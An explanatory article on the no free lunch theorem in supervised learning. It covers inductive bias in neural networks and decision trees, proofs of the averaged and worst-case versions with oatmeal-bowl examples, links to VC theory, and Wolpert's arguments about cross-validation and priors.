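# The no free lunch theorem and the trade-off between inductive biases

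## Learning from examples and the assumptions it needs

The no free lunch theorem is a result in machine learning, the study of how computers can work out general rules from examples. David Wolpert, who published the best-known version in 1996, proved that all learning methods predict unseen cases equally well on average across every possible problem. Practical methods predict unseen cases well because their assumptions suit the problems people give them. An assumption that helps on one problem can hurt on another, and researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice and whether anyone can avoid it.

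### Supervised learning

The theorem concerns supervised learning, in which a computer learns from examples that each pair an input with its correct label. An email might be labelled as spam or not, a photograph with the animal it shows, and a customer's row in a bank's records with whether the customer repaid. These examples make up the training set. A learning algorithm, or learner, turns a training set into a prediction rule, which must give a label for every possible input, including those not in the training set. The learner's task is to recover the target function, which is the true assignment of labels to inputs.

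*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal as a small example. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible bowls. A target function labels each of the eight "tasty" or "not tasty", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible target functions. If the training set contains six of the bowls with their labels, the learner has to return a rule that also labels the other two.

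Most learners pick from a narrower set of rules, called the model class, rather than from all 256. For example, the class of rules that depend only on temperature has four members: only hot bowls are tasty, only cold bowls are tasty, all bowls are tasty, and no bowls are tasty.

Real labels are often noisy, and then no rule is perfect. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives the example of guessing sex from height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, any rule that uses only height will be wrong for at least 40% of people of that height. The best rule gives each input its more probable label.

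Researchers measure a rule's error in several ways. Training error is the share of training examples that the rule gets wrong. Risk is the expected error on a new example from a given distribution, which specifies how probable each input and label is. It counts every input, including those in the training set. Off-training-set error counts only inputs outside the training set. Suppose all eight bowls are equally likely, and a learner has memorised the six it saw and mislabels the other two. Its training error is 0%, its risk is 25% (2/8), and its off-training-set error is 100% (2/2).

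Most learning theory uses risk, but Wolpert argued that off-training-set error is the more natural measure of generalisation, and stated his theorem in those terms. A program can lower its risk by memorising training examples, as the oatmeal example shows. The two measures are nearly equal when the possible inputs vastly outnumber the training examples. For example, a program that sorts photographs will almost never be given an exact copy of one it trained on.

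### Why the data never fix the next value

Suppose someone measures a quantity at x = 1, 2 and 3 and gets 2, 4 and 6. Most people would expect 8 at x = 4, from the rule y = 2x. But consider

y = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

The added term is zero at 1, 2 and 3, so this curve passes through all three points whatever number c is. At x = 4 it gives 8 + 6c, which is 14 if c = 1 and 2 if c = −1. Setting c = (v − 8)/6 gives any value v. A fourth measurement would fix c, but a new term with the extra factor (x − 4) would then leave the value at x = 5 undetermined in the same way. The same construction works after any finite number of measurements.

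People still extrapolate by preferring some curves to others. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe a physicist who has measured the force needed to pull objects of different weights across a rough surface. The points lie almost on a straight line. A wiggly curve passes through all of them, while the line misses most by a little. The physicist chooses the line, reasoning that the points would hardly align so closely by chance. But if the wiggly curve were true, the line would have a high risk, and the physicist cannot tell from the measurements alone which is true.

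The physicist's preference is an inductive bias. The term goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples (quoted by Gordon and desJardins). *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues, 2025) gives a logical version that follows Mitchell's later work. It defines a learner's inductive bias as a minimal set of assumptions from which, together with the training data and a new input, the learner's prediction can be deduced. The three measurements above imply nothing about x = 4 without some such assumption, but if the rule is a straight line, they imply the value 8. David Hume saw this difficulty in 1739. As Henderson explains in *The Problem of Induction*, Hume argued that logic cannot prove that unobserved cases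 resemble observed ones and that an appeal to experience would be circular.

A bias can be a hard limit, such as a small model class, or a preference within a large one. Either kind has a drawback, which is easy to calculate in the oatmeal example. If tastiness depends only on temperature, a learner restricted to temperature rules needs one hot bowl and one cold bowl to get all eight right. If tastiness depends only on smell, every temperature rule mislabels exactly four of the eight bowls, however much data the learner has. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) make the general point that a bias often reduces flexibility so that the learner needs fewer examples, and that a bias that does not match the problem constrains the learner too strongly.

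### Where the bias sits in a neural network

A neural network is a prediction rule made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the training error. In a large network, many settings of the weights fit the training data, and several design choices affect which one training reaches.

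The most visible choice is the architecture, the form of the network that is fixed before training. It affects how many examples a task takes. Convolutional networks, for instance, learn to classify images from less data than fully connected ones. The activation function matters too. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed activation functions of a transformer (the architecture behind today's large language models) with ones they had fitted to a particular task, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The altered network learned to add four-digit numbers two to three times as fast.

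Initial weights, the values from which training starts, can matter as much. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, cite a case in which a network with random initial weights needed roughly 20,000 examples to learn a new linguistic rule. The same architecture needed 100 once researchers had tuned its initial weights on related tasks. Pretraining, or training on a large general dataset before the task at hand, also sets the initial weights, so the choice of pretraining data is another source of bias. It is less clear how long this effect lasts. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) argues that enough further training can erase the influence of the initial weights but not that of the activation function.

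Regularisation is any pressure on training besides the fit to the data. A common kind, L2, penalises large weights, so when two settings of the weights fit equally well, training favours the one with smaller weights.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimiser, the procedure that decides how to change the weights at each step, affects what a network learns to compute as well as how fast it learns. In one of their demonstrations, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits two at a time. Its accuracy on the earlier digits fell much more sharply with Adam, a standard optimiser, than with an alternative named Shampoo.

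Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, isolated the optimiser more strictly. They trained networks to forecast the next day's price swings in large American shares, and gave each pair of optimisers identical initial weights and the same data in the same order. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the two networks disagreed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as repeated runs with a single optimiser did. Their predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, but the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it, so their accuracy was nearly the same. Share prices are very noisy, which makes it unusually easy for different functions to be about equally accurate, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other data. It is still a clean case of bias, since only the optimiser differed between the two networks.

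### What four common models assume

A fully connected network links every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. It assumes very little about the input. Any part may interact with any other, and the network would learn equally well if the pixels of every photograph were scrambled in the same way. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) explain in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* that the orientation of the data doesn't matter either. If the columns "age" and "weight" in a table were replaced with two rotated mixtures of them, the learning procedure would give the same result. In their tests, neural networks also tended to learn smooth functions, which have no sudden jumps.

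A convolutional network slides the same small filter across the whole input. This design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture. Both assumptions suit photographs well.

In a transformer, self-attention represents each element of the input, such as a word, as a weighted average of all the elements, with weights that depend on the elements themselves. Mijangos and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that any element may relate to any other. Self-attention has no built-in order, so designers supply each element's position separately. Networks that generate text use a masked version, which does assume an order because each word can draw only on itself and the words before it.

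A decision tree applies a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives an example for credit applications. The tree rejects anyone who already has a loan with the bank, then anyone whose balance is below 10,354.5, and accepts the rest if they are older than 26.5. Such a rule assumes that each feature is meaningful by itself and that the answer can jump at a threshold. Trees are poorly suited to a boundary like "debt exceeds income", because it runs diagonally across two features and a tree has to approximate it with a staircase of small steps.

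### When the data change

The definition of risk above assumes that the training examples and the new examples come from the same distribution. In practice they often do not, and this difference is called distribution shift. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new data from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from a different distribution.

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) separates three kinds of shift, which a spam filter can illustrate. In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays fixed, as when an office takes on foreign clients and receives email on subjects the filter has rarely seen. In label shift, the frequency of the labels changes, as when spam grows from a tenth of the mail to half. In concept drift, the relation itself changes, so that the same input calls for a different label,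 as when people come to want a newsletter that they all used to report as spam. The kinds often occur together. In one of the paper's datasets, which consists of 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, hairstyles and clothing changed a great deal, and so did the cues that distinguish boys from girls.

Inductive bias matters more under distribution shift, because the new inputs may lie where the training data were sparse. The curves with c = 0 and c = 1 agree at x = 1, 2 and 3, but differ by 6 at x = 4 and by 504 at x = 10.

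One possible protection is to use an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, for example by averaging them. The strongest methods for tabular data in the comparison by Grinsztajn and colleagues were ensembles of decision trees. Random forests train each tree on a different random sample of the data and combine their predictions (bagging), while boosting adds trees one after another, each trained to correct the remaining errors.

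### Four views of the theorem

Researchers agree that every learner needs some bias. Wolpert concludes that without an assumption about the world, nobody has reason to prefer one learner to another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that many standard learners take a model class as an input alongside the data, and that one can justify such a learner relative to that class. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems share a good deal of simple structure, so one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can serve for most of them. Teney and colleagues doubt that one architecture can be best across such a wide range of problems, and their experiments support the view that different tasks need different biases. Much of the disagreement is about questions that experiments can address: whether more data or pretraining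 removes the differences between architectures, whether the model that does best on familiar data stays best when the data change, and whether choosing among models or combining them avoids the trade-off.

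## The theorem and its proof

Two results are called the "no free lunch theorem". In the averaged version, every learner has the same average off-training-set error over all possible target functions. In the worst-case version, every learner does badly on some task that another learner would solve perfectly. People disagree about what the theorem means, but they accept both proofs.

### The averaged theorem

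The averaged version comes from Wolpert (1996), *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Schaffer (1994) had already published a version in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, which referred to Wolpert's earlier work. Wolpert credits the name to the computer scientist David Haussler.

In the oatmeal example, a learner has seen six of the eight bowls with their labels and must label the other two. Each unseen bowl could be tasty or not, so four of the 256 target functions still fit the data. Suppose the learner guesses "not tasty" for bowl A and "tasty" for bowl B.

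| True label of A | True label of B | Wrong guesses | Off-training-set error |
|---|---|---|---|
| not tasty | tasty | 0 | 0 |
| not tasty | not tasty | 1 | 1/2 |
| tasty | tasty | 1 | 1/2 |
| tasty | not tasty | 2 | 1 |

The mean error is 1/2. Any other pair of guesses gives the same four errors in a different order, so its mean is also 1/2, whatever the reasoning behind the guesses. For example, if all six known bowls were tasty, a learner that expects more tasty bowls and a learner that expects the pattern to reverse both have a mean error of 1/2.

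The result extends from one training set to all of them. The 256 target functions fall into 64 groups of four, where the functions in each group agree on the six seen bowls. Every function in a group produces the same training set, so the learner returns the same rule for all four and averages 1/2 on them. Because this holds for every group, the learner also averages 1/2 over all 256 functions.

The general proof works by counting functions. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state the theorem for n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs in the training set. The training set fixes m labels and leaves k choices for each of the other n − m, so exactly k^(n−m) functions fit the data. Fixing the label of one unseen input leaves k^(n−m−1) of them. Each label is therefore correct at that input in exactly 1/k of the functions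 that fit, so whatever the learner guesses there, its average error over those functions is 1 − 1/k. This holds at every unseen input, so it also holds for the average over all of them. The result equals the error of random guessing, which is 1/2 with two labels and 9/10 with ten.

The same counting shows that all learners have the same distribution of errors across functions, as well as the same average. With two labels and 20 unseen inputs, 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 functions fit the data. Any learner gets all 20 inputs right for one of these functions, makes one mistake for 20 of them and makes two mistakes for 190. So every learner has an error of 10% or less on exactly 211 of the functions, or about 0.02%, but which 211 depends on the learner.

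Noisy labels do not change the result. In the version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe, an unseen bowl is tasty with some probability q, and every value of q from 0 to 1 counts equally. A guess of "tasty" is wrong with probability 1 − q and a guess of "not tasty" with probability q, and both probabilities average 1/2 over the values of q.

### What a good bias costs

Since the total error is fixed, a learner that does better than chance on some targets must do worse than chance on others. In the oatmeal example, suppose a learner checks whether temperature alone explains the six bowls it has seen. If so, it applies the temperature rule to the other two, and otherwise it guesses. Any six of the eight bowls include both hot and cold ones, so the learner makes no mistakes on the four targets that depend only on temperature.

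Twelve other targets match a temperature rule on the six seen bowls but break it on at least one unseen bowl. The learner's average error on these is 2/3. For the remaining 240 targets, no temperature rule fits the six seen bowls, and the learner's average error is 1/2. The overall mean is still 1/2, because the learner's higher error on the twelve targets offsets its perfect scores on the four temperature rules. Anyone who thinks those twelve targets are less likely than the four temperature rules has a reason to use this learner.

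von Luxburg and Schölkopf draw the same trade-off as two curves of performance over all possible distributions. A general-purpose learner has a low, flat curve. A specialised learner has a high peak over the distributions it suits and lies lower elsewhere. The area under both curves is the same.

### The worst-case theorem

The averaged theorem measures error only on unseen inputs. The worst-case theorem uses ordinary risk, which also counts inputs from the training set, and assumes the training examples are a random sample from the same distribution as the new ones. Its standard statement is in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014).

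Suppose there are two labels, and the training set has m examples, where m is less than half the number of possible inputs. Then for every learner there is a task with two properties:

- some prediction rule has a risk of zero on it;
- with probability at least 1/7, the learner receives a training set that leads it to a rule with a risk of at least 1/8.

Another learner could solve this task perfectly, for example one that ignores the data and always returns the right rule.

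The proof starts with any 2m inputs. There are 2^(2m) ways to label them, and each labelling defines a task in which all 2m inputs are equally likely. The proof then averages the learner's risk over all these tasks.

1. Fix the inputs that appear in the training set. There are at most m different ones, since some may repeat, so at least m of the 2m inputs are unseen.
2. Take one unseen input, v. Pair up the labellings so that the two in each pair differ only at v. Both produce the same training set, so the learner gives the same answer at v for both. The answer is right for one and wrong for the other, so the learner's average error at v is 1/2.
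3. A new example is an unseen input with probability at least 1/2, and the learner is then wrong half the time on average. Its average risk over all the tasks is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
4. This holds for every choice of training inputs, so it also holds on average over random training sets. If the average over all tasks is at least 1/4, at least one task gives the learner an expected risk of at least 1/4.

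The last step finds a bad task without identifying it. Mathematicians call this technique the probabilistic method.

What remains is to turn an expected risk of 1/4 into a probability. Let p be the probability that the learner's risk on the bad task is more than 1/8. The risk is at most 1 in those cases and at most 1/8 in the others, so the expected risk is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since it is also at least 1/4,

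1/4 ≤ p + (1 − p)/8 = 1/8 + 7p/8,

which gives p ≥ 1/7.

The bound of 1/4 is slightly below the learner's actual average risk. Suppose a learner draws three examples at random from six bowls, memorises them and guesses the rest. Each bowl stays unseen with probability (5/6)³, or about 58%, so the learner's average risk is half that, about 29%.

Choosing more than 2m inputs raises the lower bound on risk. If the tasks use N inputs, at least N − m are unseen, and the average risk is at least (1 − m/N)/2. With N = 100m, this bound is 0.495. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the limiting form, in which for any sample size and any learner, some task with a perfect rule gives an expected risk arbitrarily close to 1/2. Using more labels also raises the bound. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, give a version where the expected risk with p labels is at least (p − 1)/(2p), or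 0.45 with ten labels.

*No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, August 2025) proves the worst-case theorem in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The proof follows the textbook closely. Hirata reported at a conference that December, in *No-Free-Lunch Theorem for ML in Isabelle/HOL* (2025), that the textbook's proof takes two pages and the Isabelle version 435 lines. Part of the extra length is a separate proof of the pairing argument in step 2.

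### What happens without each condition

The averaged theorem depends on three conditions. Changing any of them can give some learners an advantage.

The proof takes a uniform average, giving equal weight to every target function. Suppose instead that the two unseen bowls are both "not tasty" with probability 70%, and that the other three possibilities have probability 10% each. A learner that guesses "not tasty" twice then has an average error of 20%, while one that guesses "tasty" twice has an average error of 80%. Researchers dispute whether the uniform average is relevant to the real world. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* accepts the mathematics but argues that the uniform average matters only in a uniformly random universe.

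But unequal weights do not always help. Suppose the two unseen bowls always share a label, and are equally likely to be both tasty or both not, so two of the four possibilities have no weight. A learner that guesses the same label for both bowls is right about both or wrong about both, and a learner that guesses one of each is always right about one. Both average 1/2. Wolpert (2020) similarly argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that evidence against a uniform distribution of real problems does not by itself show which search algorithm to use to find the best of many options.

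Learners differ in ordinary risk even under a uniform average. Suppose there are eight equally likely bowls and a learner has seen six. Its average risk is 1/8 if it memorises the labels it has seen, 1/2 if it calls every bowl tasty, and 7/8 if it reverses every label it has seen. Off-training-set error removes these differences. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that it is not clearly the better measure when labels are noisy, since a learner that has seen an input once still has to estimate its most probable label.

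**A suitable loss.** A loss is a rule for how heavily to penalize each kind of mistake. The proof so far has used zero-one loss, which is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right answer. Squared loss is the square of the difference between the guess and the true label. Suppose the labels 0, 1 and 2 are equally common at an unseen input. Always guessing 1 gives squared losses of 1, 0 and 1, which average 2/3. Always guessing 0 gives squared losses of 0, 1 and 4, which average 5/3.

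The theorem still holds for any loss function that gives every guess the same total loss over all possible true labels. Zero-one loss has this property because every guess is right for one label and wrong for all the others. Squared loss lacks it because a guess in the middle of the range has a lower total loss than a guess at either end. But a learner can always guess the middle without looking at the training set, so this advantage does not come from learning. Under a uniform average the data still carry no information about unseen labels, and the best a learner can do is choose the guess with the lowest average loss over all labels.

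The proof of the worst-case theorem averages over labellings only to show that a bad one exists, so the theorem does not assume that all labellings are equally likely in the world. The theorem does require the training set to be small relative to the number of possible inputs. If the learner has seen every possible input and there is no noise, memorising the labels gives zero risk on every task.

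### How the theorem fits with learning theory

Statistical learning theory contains many proofs that particular learners work. Some show that a learner is consistent, meaning that its risk approaches the lowest possible risk as the training set grows without limit. The k-nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new input the most common label among the k most similar training examples, is consistent for every distribution, provided that k grows at a suitable rate with the size of the training set.

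Consistency concerns a fixed task as the number of examples grows, whereas in the worst-case no free lunch theorem the number of examples is fixed before the task is chosen. Sutherland (2024) points out in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* that the bad task depends on both the learner and the sample size, so there may be no single task on which a learner keeps failing as the number of examples grows.

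A learner that memorises its examples and guesses the labels of all other inputs shows how both can be true. Suppose it has 5,000 random examples. If there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, it has seen nearly all of them, and its average risk over all labellings is about 0.3%. If there are a million, its average risk is about 49.8%. In both cases the risk goes to zero as the number of examples grows. But for any fixed number of examples, a large enough set of inputs keeps the average risk near 1/2. Consistency therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular number of examples will be enough.

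Other results do give a number, by limiting the model class. Suppose the target belongs to a class of H rules, and the learner returns any rule in the class that fits the data. A rule with a risk above ε fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that at least one such rule in the class fits is therefore at most H·e^(−εm). For the four temperature rules and an ε of 10%, 44 examples bring this bound below 5%. So if tastiness depends only on temperature, 44 random bowls give at least a 95% chance of a risk of 10% or less, however common or rare each kind of bowl is.

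The same formula gives almost no guarantee when applied to all possible functions. With n inputs there are 2^n functions, so for ε = 1/8 the bound is below 1 only when m is more than about 5.5n. The worst-case theorem covers samples smaller than n/2, so the two results do not conflict.

Many useful classes are infinite, so theorists measure them by their VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, instead of their size. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that answer "yes" to every number below some threshold and "no" to the rest form an infinite class with a VC dimension of 1. A single number can get either label, but no threshold can give "no" to the smaller of two numbers and "yes" to the larger.

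The no free lunch proof works inside any class that can label 2m inputs in every way, because it uses only those labellings. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that m examples are then too few to learn the class. Of unlimited classes they write, "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." If the VC dimension is finite, some number of examples gives a guarantee for every task in the class, but if it is infinite, no number does.

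Even in a class with a finite VC dimension d, the worst case improves only gradually with more examples. Sutherland proves that with m > d/2 examples, the learner has a risk above (d − 1)/(32m) on some task in the class, with probability above 1%. For d = 101 and m = 10,000, this bound is about 0.03%. The proof puts nearly all the probability on one input, so that the learner rarely sees the others, and then applies the worst-case theorem to them.

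These guarantees require someone to choose the class, and its size does not show whether the choice is a good one. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with whole numbers from 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps around at 19. A learner knows that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The line f(x) = x fits these values. So does a cubic curve of the kind that fitted the three measurements earlier:

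f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

The line belongs to a class of 361 straight lines, and the cubic to a class of 361 curves that all begin x³ − 4x². Because the classes are the same size, size gives no reason to prefer the line. Learning theory also gives both classes the same protection against overfitting, which means fitting the training data much better than new data. But if the target is the straight line, the cubic class will usually fail to fit even the training data, and vice versa.

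### Guarantees before and after seeing the data

Wolpert has stressed another difference since 1996. Most guarantees in learning theory hold for any fixed target and give probabilities over the random draw of training examples, whereas the averaged theorem fixes the training set and averages over the targets that could have produced it. Wolpert argues that people need the second kind of statement, because they know the data but not the target.

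Suppose someone chooses the rule "always answer yes" before seeing any data, then tests it on 20 random inputs out of a million and finds that it gets all 20 right. Learning theory guarantees that if the rule were wrong on at least half of all inputs, it would pass this test with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. The rule therefore seems almost certain to be good.

For any 20 different inputs, about one in a million of all possible target functions outputs yes on every one. Among those targets, the rule's average error on the remaining inputs is still exactly 1/2. Both calculations are correct. The guarantee limits how often a bad rule will pass the test, but the probability that a rule which has passed is bad also depends on how common good and bad cases were to begin with. If all targets are equally likely, targets that nearly always output yes are so rare that a pass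 is almost certainly luck, but if such targets are reasonably common, a pass is strong evidence.

This is why Wolpert argues that a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large training set do not together make a low off-training-set error probable without some assumption about which targets are likely. He adds that such an assumption is still needed when the input space is large, even though risk and off-training-set error are then almost equal.

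### When some inputs are much more common than others

The worst-case proof uses tasks in which every input is equally likely. Real data are rarely like that. In English text, for example, a few words make up much of the total. Critics have argued that the theorem therefore has little relevance to practice. This objection concerns how often each input appears, whereas the objection to averaging uniformly over targets concerns how the labels depend on the inputs.

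Suzuki and Wang answer it with a version of the theorem for distributions of limited Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For a distribution Q and a number α between 0 and 1, it is

H_α(Q) = ln(Σ Q(x)^α) / (1 − α),

where the sum runs over all inputs x, and the case α = 1 is the limit as α approaches 1. The quantity e^(H_α) acts as an effective number of inputs. If eight bowls are equally likely, it is 8 for every α. If one bowl has a probability of 93% and the other seven have 1% each, it is about 1.5 at α = 1. At α = 0 it is still 8, because that case counts every possible input equally, however rare.

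Their theorem assumes that the effective number of inputs is at most 2n₀ and that the learner has at most n₀ examples. With two labels, every learner still has an expected risk of at least 1/4 for some distribution within this limit and some target function. The proof applies the original theorem to a uniform distribution over 2n₀ inputs.

The hard case is thus still a uniform distribution, but on a smaller set of inputs. The theorem shows that limiting entropy cannot by itself guarantee success with fewer examples than half the effective number of inputs. It does not show that learning is hard when a few inputs are much more common than the rest.

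Suzuki and Wang also prove a result in the other direction, for learners that ignore the order of the training examples. If the training set is many times larger than the effective number of examples, counting each input together with its label, the risk stays close to the training error, however large the model. The theorem guarantees a risk less than 0.1 above the training error only when the multiple is in the tens of thousands or more. The result helps to explain why networks that generalise well on real images fail when researchers replace the labels with random ones. With ten possible labels, random labelling makes the effective number of examples ten times as large, so the theorem requires at least ten times as much data.

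The guarantee is hard to use in practice. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that estimating the entropy reliably takes at least as much data as learning does. The effective number of inputs is also very large for data such as photographs. If a million random photographs contain no exact duplicates, that number is almost certainly in the billions or more, far above the sample size. A learner that learns well from a million photographs must therefore rely on some further regularity, such as similar pictures tending to have the same label.

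## The view that no learner can be preferred without assumptions about the world

Wolpert holds that a learner's success always depends partly on the world, and that mathematics alone cannot show that the world suits the learner. In his view, nobody can justify preferring one learner to another without an assumption about which targets are likely. This claim is about justification, and in 1996 Wolpert wrote that "no claim is being made" that all algorithms are equivalent in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that he attributed the differences in performance to the uneven distribution of real problems. He also recommends particular methods. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert 2021) praises stacking, a way of combining several learners, and reports that it beat 203 other algorithms at predicting links in networks.

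### Performance as a match between learner and world

The core of Wolpert's position is a formula for a learner's expected off-training-set error, given the training data d:

expected error = Σ P(h | d) · P(f | d) · M(f, h), summed over all rules h and all targets f.

P(h | d) is the probability that the learner returns the rule h after seeing the data d. P(f | d) is the probability that the target is f, given the same data. M(f, h) is the off-training-set error of h when f is the target. The first factor describes only the learner, and the second describes only the world. A sum of this kind is an inner product, which measures how well two lists of numbers align.

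One unseen bowl of oatmeal is enough to show how it works. Suppose the learner guesses "tasty" with probability a, and the bowl is tasty with probability b. The guess is right with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1/2 + 2(a − 1/2)(b − 1/2).

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, the learner is right 74% of the time. If b is 0.2, the same learner is right 26% of the time. If b is 0.5, it is right half the time whatever a is. The learner's confidence raises its accuracy above one half only if a and b are on the same side of 0.5.

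The second factor depends on the prior as well as the training data. The prior is the probability of each target before anyone has seen data. When labels have no noise, six known bowls rule out every target that conflicts with them, but the four remaining targets keep the relative probabilities they had in the prior.

People often choose a prior without writing it down. Wolpert gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers have spent thousands of person-years on it. He presumes that their algorithms now match the kinds of route that interest them, although nobody has stated the distribution of those routes.

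### Why a non-uniform world is not enough

Wolpert agrees with his critics that real problems are not spread evenly over all possible targets, but says that this does not help anyone choose a learner.

Under the prior that puts 70% on both unseen bowls being "not tasty", a learner that guesses "not tasty" twice has an expected error of 20%. Three other priors are just as uneven, each putting 70% on a different possibility and 10% on each of the rest. The same learner's expected error is 80% if the favoured possibility is "both tasty" and 50% if it is either of the mixed ones. Its average over the four priors is 50%.

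In general, a prior over T targets is a list of T probabilities that add up to 1. In a uniform average over all such lists, every target has probability 1/T, because no position in the list is special. A learner's expected error under a prior is the average of its errors on the targets, weighted by the prior. So averaging over all priors gives the same result as averaging equally over all targets, and every learner again has the same average error.

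Wolpert calls the need for assumptions about the world the main message of the theorems. Assuming only that the world is non-uniform does not justify preferring a learner, because the non-uniformity may favor a different one.

### Cross-validation and its opposite

Researchers usually choose among learners by cross-validation. They hold back part of the training data, train each candidate on the rest, and keep the one with the lowest error on the held-back part. Wolpert uses this procedure in his most striking example.

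Two scientists have the same list of favourite learners. Scientist A chooses among them by cross-validation. Scientist B runs the same tests but keeps the learner with the highest error, a rule Wolpert calls anti-cross-validation.

1. Each scientist has fixed the candidates and the selection rule in advance, so each one's whole procedure turns any training set into a single prediction rule.
2. Each procedure is therefore a learner in the sense that the theorem uses.
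3. The theorem gives all learners the same average off-training-set error, so A and B tie.

A small case shows how B can win. Suppose there are six possible bowls, and the scientists know the labels of three, chosen at random. Their two candidates are "always guess tasty" and "always guess not tasty". Cross-validation then keeps the label that is more common among the three known bowls, while anti-cross-validation keeps the other label. Their average errors on the three unseen bowls depend on how many of the six bowls are tasty:

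| Tasty bowls among the six | Number of targets | Error of A (cross-validation) | Error of B (anti-cross-validation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 6 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 or 5 | 12 | 17% | 83% |
| 2 or 4 | 30 | 53% | 47% |
| 3 | 20 | 70% | 30% |
| All targets | 64 | 50% | 50% |

If exactly three bowls are tasty, a sample of mostly tasty bowls leaves more bowls that are not tasty than bowls that are, so the label that is rarer in the sample is the better guess for an unseen bowl. Similarly, a card player who has seen mostly red cards from a full pack should expect the next card to be black.

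B has the lower error on 50 of the 64 targets, but never by more than 40 percentage points. A has the lower error on the other 14, by 67 or 100 points. The Santa Fe Institute, where Wolpert works, says more generally that one algorithm can be a bit better than another in most circumstances, but only by being far worse in the rest.

The last line of the table averages over all targets, but some individual priors also favour B. If only the 20 targets with three tasty bowls were possible, B would do better than a coin toss and A would do worse. Wolpert uses a similar case to argue against the claim that a method such as cross-validation is sure to succeed if any method can.

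Wolpert does not recommend anti-cross-validation, and concedes that targets on which it wins are hard to construct in practice. He treats cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, which tests a theory with experiments done after it was proposed. By the inner-product formula, scientists' trust in cross-validation must correspond to some belief about which targets are likely. Scientists argue about whether to favour smooth or simple functions but not about whether to test on held-out data, yet nobody has written down the belief that would justify such testing. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that learning theory does give a reason to prefer cross-validation, relative to the candidates it chooses among.

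The table also shows a possible reason to prefer A, which can beat B by 100 points but never loses to B by more than 40. Wolpert calls such an asymmetry a head-to-head distinction and notes that the theorem permits it, since only the two averages have to be equal. In 2020 he speculated that such distinctions might eventually justify cross-validation. A year later he added that, under the usual form of Bayesian decision theory, they give no reason to choose one method over another. In that theory the best choice is the one with the lowest expected loss, and under a uniform prior the expected losses are equal. Someone who instead wants to avoid falling far behind a rival method would choose A.

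### Learning from past problems

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that we cannot avoid the theorem by learning which targets are likely from the problems people have already solved.

Suppose twelve people each taste the same eight bowls of oatmeal, and a learner knows which bowls nine of them like. Each person's taste is one of 2⁸ = 256 functions, so the other three people could have any of 256³ combinations of tastes, about 16.8 million. Each possible taste for the tenth person appears in exactly 256² = 65,536 of these combinations. Even if temperature alone decided the tastes of all nine known people, counting the combinations gives no reason to expect that it decides the tenth person's.

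If there are N problems, each with n inputs and k possible labels per input, then k^((N−m)n) continuations remain after the learner has seen m problems in full. Any given function is the next problem in k^((N−m−1)n) of them. The proof treats each problem as a single input and its whole function as that input's label, then applies the original theorem.

Wolpert had made a similar point with the example of two professors, Smith and Jones, who each design search algorithms. Smith's algorithms have done better on most problems so far. One forecaster predicts that Smith will stay ahead, and another predicts that Jones will overtake Smith. The two forecasters do equally well over all possible worlds, even if Jones has only ever produced random search.

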